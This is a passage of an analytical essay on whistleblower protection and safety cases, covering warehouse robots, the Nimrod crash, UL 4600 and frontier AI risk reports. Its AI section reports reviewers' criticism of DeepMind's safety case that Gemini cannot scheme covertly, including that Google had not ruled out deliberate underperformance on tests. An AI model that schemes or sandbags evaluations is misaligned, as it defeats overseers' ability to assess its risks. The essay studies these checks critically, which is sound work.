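In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the robot could hit. He says the force was 20 times the pain threshold and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. Bruising may begin at about three times the pain threshold. The lawsuit also says a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the refrigerator's steel door.

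Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. By his account, the company had given him a $10,000 raise and praised his work the day after the impact test, less than three months before firing him. That is hard to reconcile with poor performance, though managers may have approved the raise earlier, or his work may have got worse afterwards. The test records would be better evidence. If they support his figures, Figure needed to keep people away from the robot, whatever it thought of his work.

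At OpenAI, the dispute is about how staff may talk to outsiders. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

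OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

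A lab has to control its secrets, and good intentions don't entitle an employee to ignore the rules. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule each of them broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair. Colleagues who can't tell either may stop talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the punishment. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company, and the following month it began a pilot of this with participants including METR.

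Similar complaints have come from other companies. A former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank alleges in a lawsuit that he lost his job after raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Tesla of overstretching the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often companies punish objectors, because people fired for bad work have a reason to blame something else, and objectors who accept a settlement may never appear in court.

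### What protects them

American law mostly protects people who report legal violations or unsafe workplaces. California employers, for example, may not fire someone for reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, or for complaining about dangerous working conditions. These protections could help an engineer who fears that a robot will injure the staff around it, but they are less useful to an AI researcher who thinks a filter's threshold is too loose, because no law sets that threshold.

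California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers. They don't have to show that the company broke a law if they have reasonable cause to believe that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell senior officers and directors about reports every quarter.

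But the protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even one the company has hired. This part of the law also doesn't protect employees who work on other things, though they may be the first to notice a problem. In the EU, whistleblower protections have applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and they cover a wider range of workers.

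Company policies can fill some of the remaining gaps. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, and Anthropic promised that year not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. These promises matter because staff at both companies may hold shares worth far more than their salaries. But a policy can't do much to help an employee prove that the company's stated reason for firing them isn't the real one. A lab could make that easier by agreeing in writing, before any dispute, what its staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting somebody outside management review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

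## What would justify a smaller margin?

An organisation that wants to cut a safety margin can write down why it thinks the system will still be safe, and let others look for mistakes before anything changes. In several British industries this document is called a safety case. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before they can be approved.

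A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a machine is safe enough for a stated job in a stated place. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Engineers call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. In a good safety case, they answer each defeater or state how much risk it leaves. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that a search of two decades of papers often turned up partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters.

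### A faster warehouse robot

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes at 1 m/s. Its camera system takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. By the distance formula for factory robots, with the same allowances as before, the arm must begin to stop while a person is still 1.71 m away, so the integrator paints a line there. After buying a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the warehouse wants to run the arm at 1.5 m/s without moving the line.

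The claim is that the faster arm will still stop before anyone who walks across the line can reach it. The argument is the formula. At 1.5 m/s the arm needs 0.45 seconds and 0.34 m to stop, so the minimum distance is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.45) + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.34 + 0.3 = 1.67 m

which is 4 cm less than the distance to the line. The evidence is a set of braking tests and, say, 3,000 timed detections, none slower than 0.1 seconds. That many would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are slower.

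Four centimetres isn't much, since the claim is false if the sensor reacts just 0.014 seconds later than the tests suggest. The table lists three doubts that the integrator should answer.

| Doubt | Minimum distance if the doubt is right | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor takes 0.2 seconds when several people are in view | 1.98 m | Time it in the warehouse on a busy shift |
| A heavy box lengthens the stop to 0.6 seconds | 2.02 m | Repeat the braking tests with the heaviest box |
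| Somebody runs at 3 m/s | 2.44 m | Add a barrier or move the line |

The old arrangement would have needed 2.55 m to protect someone running, so the last doubt is a reason to distrust the line rather than the new sensor.

The formula also leaves out how reliably the sensor detects people and how hard the arm hits. A faster sensor can still miss more people, such as someone crouching behind a pallet, and an arm moving at 1.5 m/s has 2.25 times the energy it had at 1 m/s. At the old speed, the new sensor would have given people an extra half a metre of room, and the warehouse has used almost all of it to run the arm faster. That may be a good trade, but the safety case should include it explicitly, along with the conditions for reversing it. For example, the integrator could log every reaction time and return the arm to 1 m/s if one exceeds 0.11 seconds.

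### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and deliberately didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team didn't read the work carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of BAE's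 reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, many people assumed it was "safe anyway", and Haddon-Cave blamed that assumption for reducing its safety case to paperwork. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured when shuttles came back with damaged seals. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in writing its safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

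He still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he thought a careful one would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident. He wanted the military to write them in-house, keep them short, involve the crews, and rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

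### Do safety cases work?

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who work in the field, found very little research on whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Disasters are too rare for a useful comparison between industries with and without safety cases, and companies seldom publish their safety cases.

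The best-known critic is the engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms, accepts this danger in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* but replies that British and Australian offshore regulators exist partly to challenge the safety cases companies write. He also points out that Leveson gave no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases.

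Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found that some companies had never examined their operations as rigorously as they did when they had to write a safety case. That is a real benefit, though the evidence for it is perceptions rather than accident counts. Researchers could get firmer evidence cheaply by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

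### A standard for driverless cars

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, applies the method to driverless cars. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced its extension to trucks. The standard lists what a company's safety case must cover, but sets no pass mark for braking or for overtaking a cyclist. "We're not standardizing the product," the engineer Phil Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard's scope, as listed by GlobalSpec, describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

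This approach suits a technology that changes quickly. But a company can follow UL 4600 without showing its safety case to the public or any outside organisation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. An assessment report gives the degree of conformity but omits the contents of the safety case. Waymo could therefore write an excellent safety case for its assertive driving without making it available to pedestrians.

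A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for automated trucks that cross state lines. UL Standards & Engagement says manufacturers would have to show that a truck is at least as safe as one without the automation. The argument would then at least have a fixed standard to meet.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google argued that a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the best humans and understood its own situation. Google's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

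Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months checking Google's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the clarity of Google's argument but say they couldn't tell whether Google had used it to decide anything. Google hadn't defined severe harm, or said whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of its roughly 185,000 employees. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on Google's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities needed to scheme in real use. Google also hadn't ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

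The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth with two accidents that involved none. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. The damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded that threshold, and it shows how much harm one bad change can do once it gets past ordinary checks.

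Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers mostly use AI safety cases to argue, just before release, that testers couldn't find anything dangerous. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but they also rely on design decisions made years earlier to reduce the danger. A similar AI safety case would cover how the developer trained the model and what it changed when problems appeared. Feakins and colleagues fear that without this, labs will repeat the "paper safety" of the Nimrod. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and would rather have developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence from the start of development.

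Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, shows how a conclusion can be right and still poorly supported. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research at very low. METR (2026) found that the staff survey behind this estimate was too small and too vague to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the estimate. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

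The same Risk Report missed a hazard. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse, and it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Unlike BAE, which had concealed its unfinished work, Anthropic disclosed its mistake. But arguing more carefully about the filters would not have reduced the risk from traffic that bypassed them.

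### Five tests

Robot integrators, device makers and AI labs don't usually write full safety cases, but each produces a document that serves part of the same purpose. The table shows how those documents do on five tests.

| | Robot integrator's risk assessment | Medical risk file and FDA summary | AI lab's system card or risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the limit fixed before the results were known? | Mostly; a committee sets contact limits, but the integrator chooses many inputs | Usually for a trial's goals; the company sets its own risk criteria and can make exceptions | Partly; labs write thresholds in advance but can reword them |
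| Does it separate a better instrument from a lower bar? | Only if it shows every input, not just the final distance | Often, if it gives both error rates for the old and new versions | Not reliably; Anthropic's biology update had no miss rate |
| Can an independent reader refuse? | Rarely before the robot starts work | Yes, for devices that need review | Not usually before release |
| Is there a stated trigger for reversing the change? | Only if the integrator adds one | Sometimes; a change control plan can block a bad update, but clearance doesn't expire | Sometimes; the EU's Code requires signatories to give the regulator conditions that would void their reasoning |
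| Can outsiders check it? | Hardly ever; it stays in a private file | Partly, through the public summary | Partly; labs publish a lot but redact some of it |

The medical documents do best, mainly because the FDA can say no. That power lets a reader insist on the other four things rather than only ask for them. It does little good if the reader doesn't use it, as QinetiQ showed.

AI labs publish far more than robot integrators, but their limits are less settled. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new definition might describe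 the danger better, but a model that falls below the revised threshold hasn't thereby passed the original test, so Anthropic should report the result under both wordings.

### Good writing and slow change

An obvious objection is that this rewards people who write well. Haddon-Cave described diagrams several yards long and safety cases padded to give them a "thud factor". Leveson, in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, warns of a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe. An AI lab can now have a model draft the argument, so good writing is even weaker evidence that the lab took care.

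The other drawback of a safety case is delay. BAE's safety case for the Nimrod took years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. If a hospital has to wait that long for a better alarm, or a programmer for a filter that stops blocking harmless code, the safety case itself does harm.

Some of these objections are reasons to write shorter safety cases. The warehouse robot's case would fit on two pages, and most of the useful work would go into the timing and braking tests. To avoid being swayed by a polished account, a reviewer can list the ways a system could hurt someone before reading what the developer wrote, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, and then try to show that the system isn't safe. Fixed rules can be even slower than safety cases. Wilkinson argues that detailed regulations could never have kept up with offshore technology, whereas a safety case lets a company propose something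 new and defend it.

The delay for a frontier model need not be long either. Barrett's six reviewers worked one day a week for three months, so the same people working full-time could have done the same hours in about three weeks. Answering their objections would take longer, and Barrett and colleagues don't settle how much a review can be sped up. But OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks and Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, so a review of that length would fit within delays the labs have already accepted.
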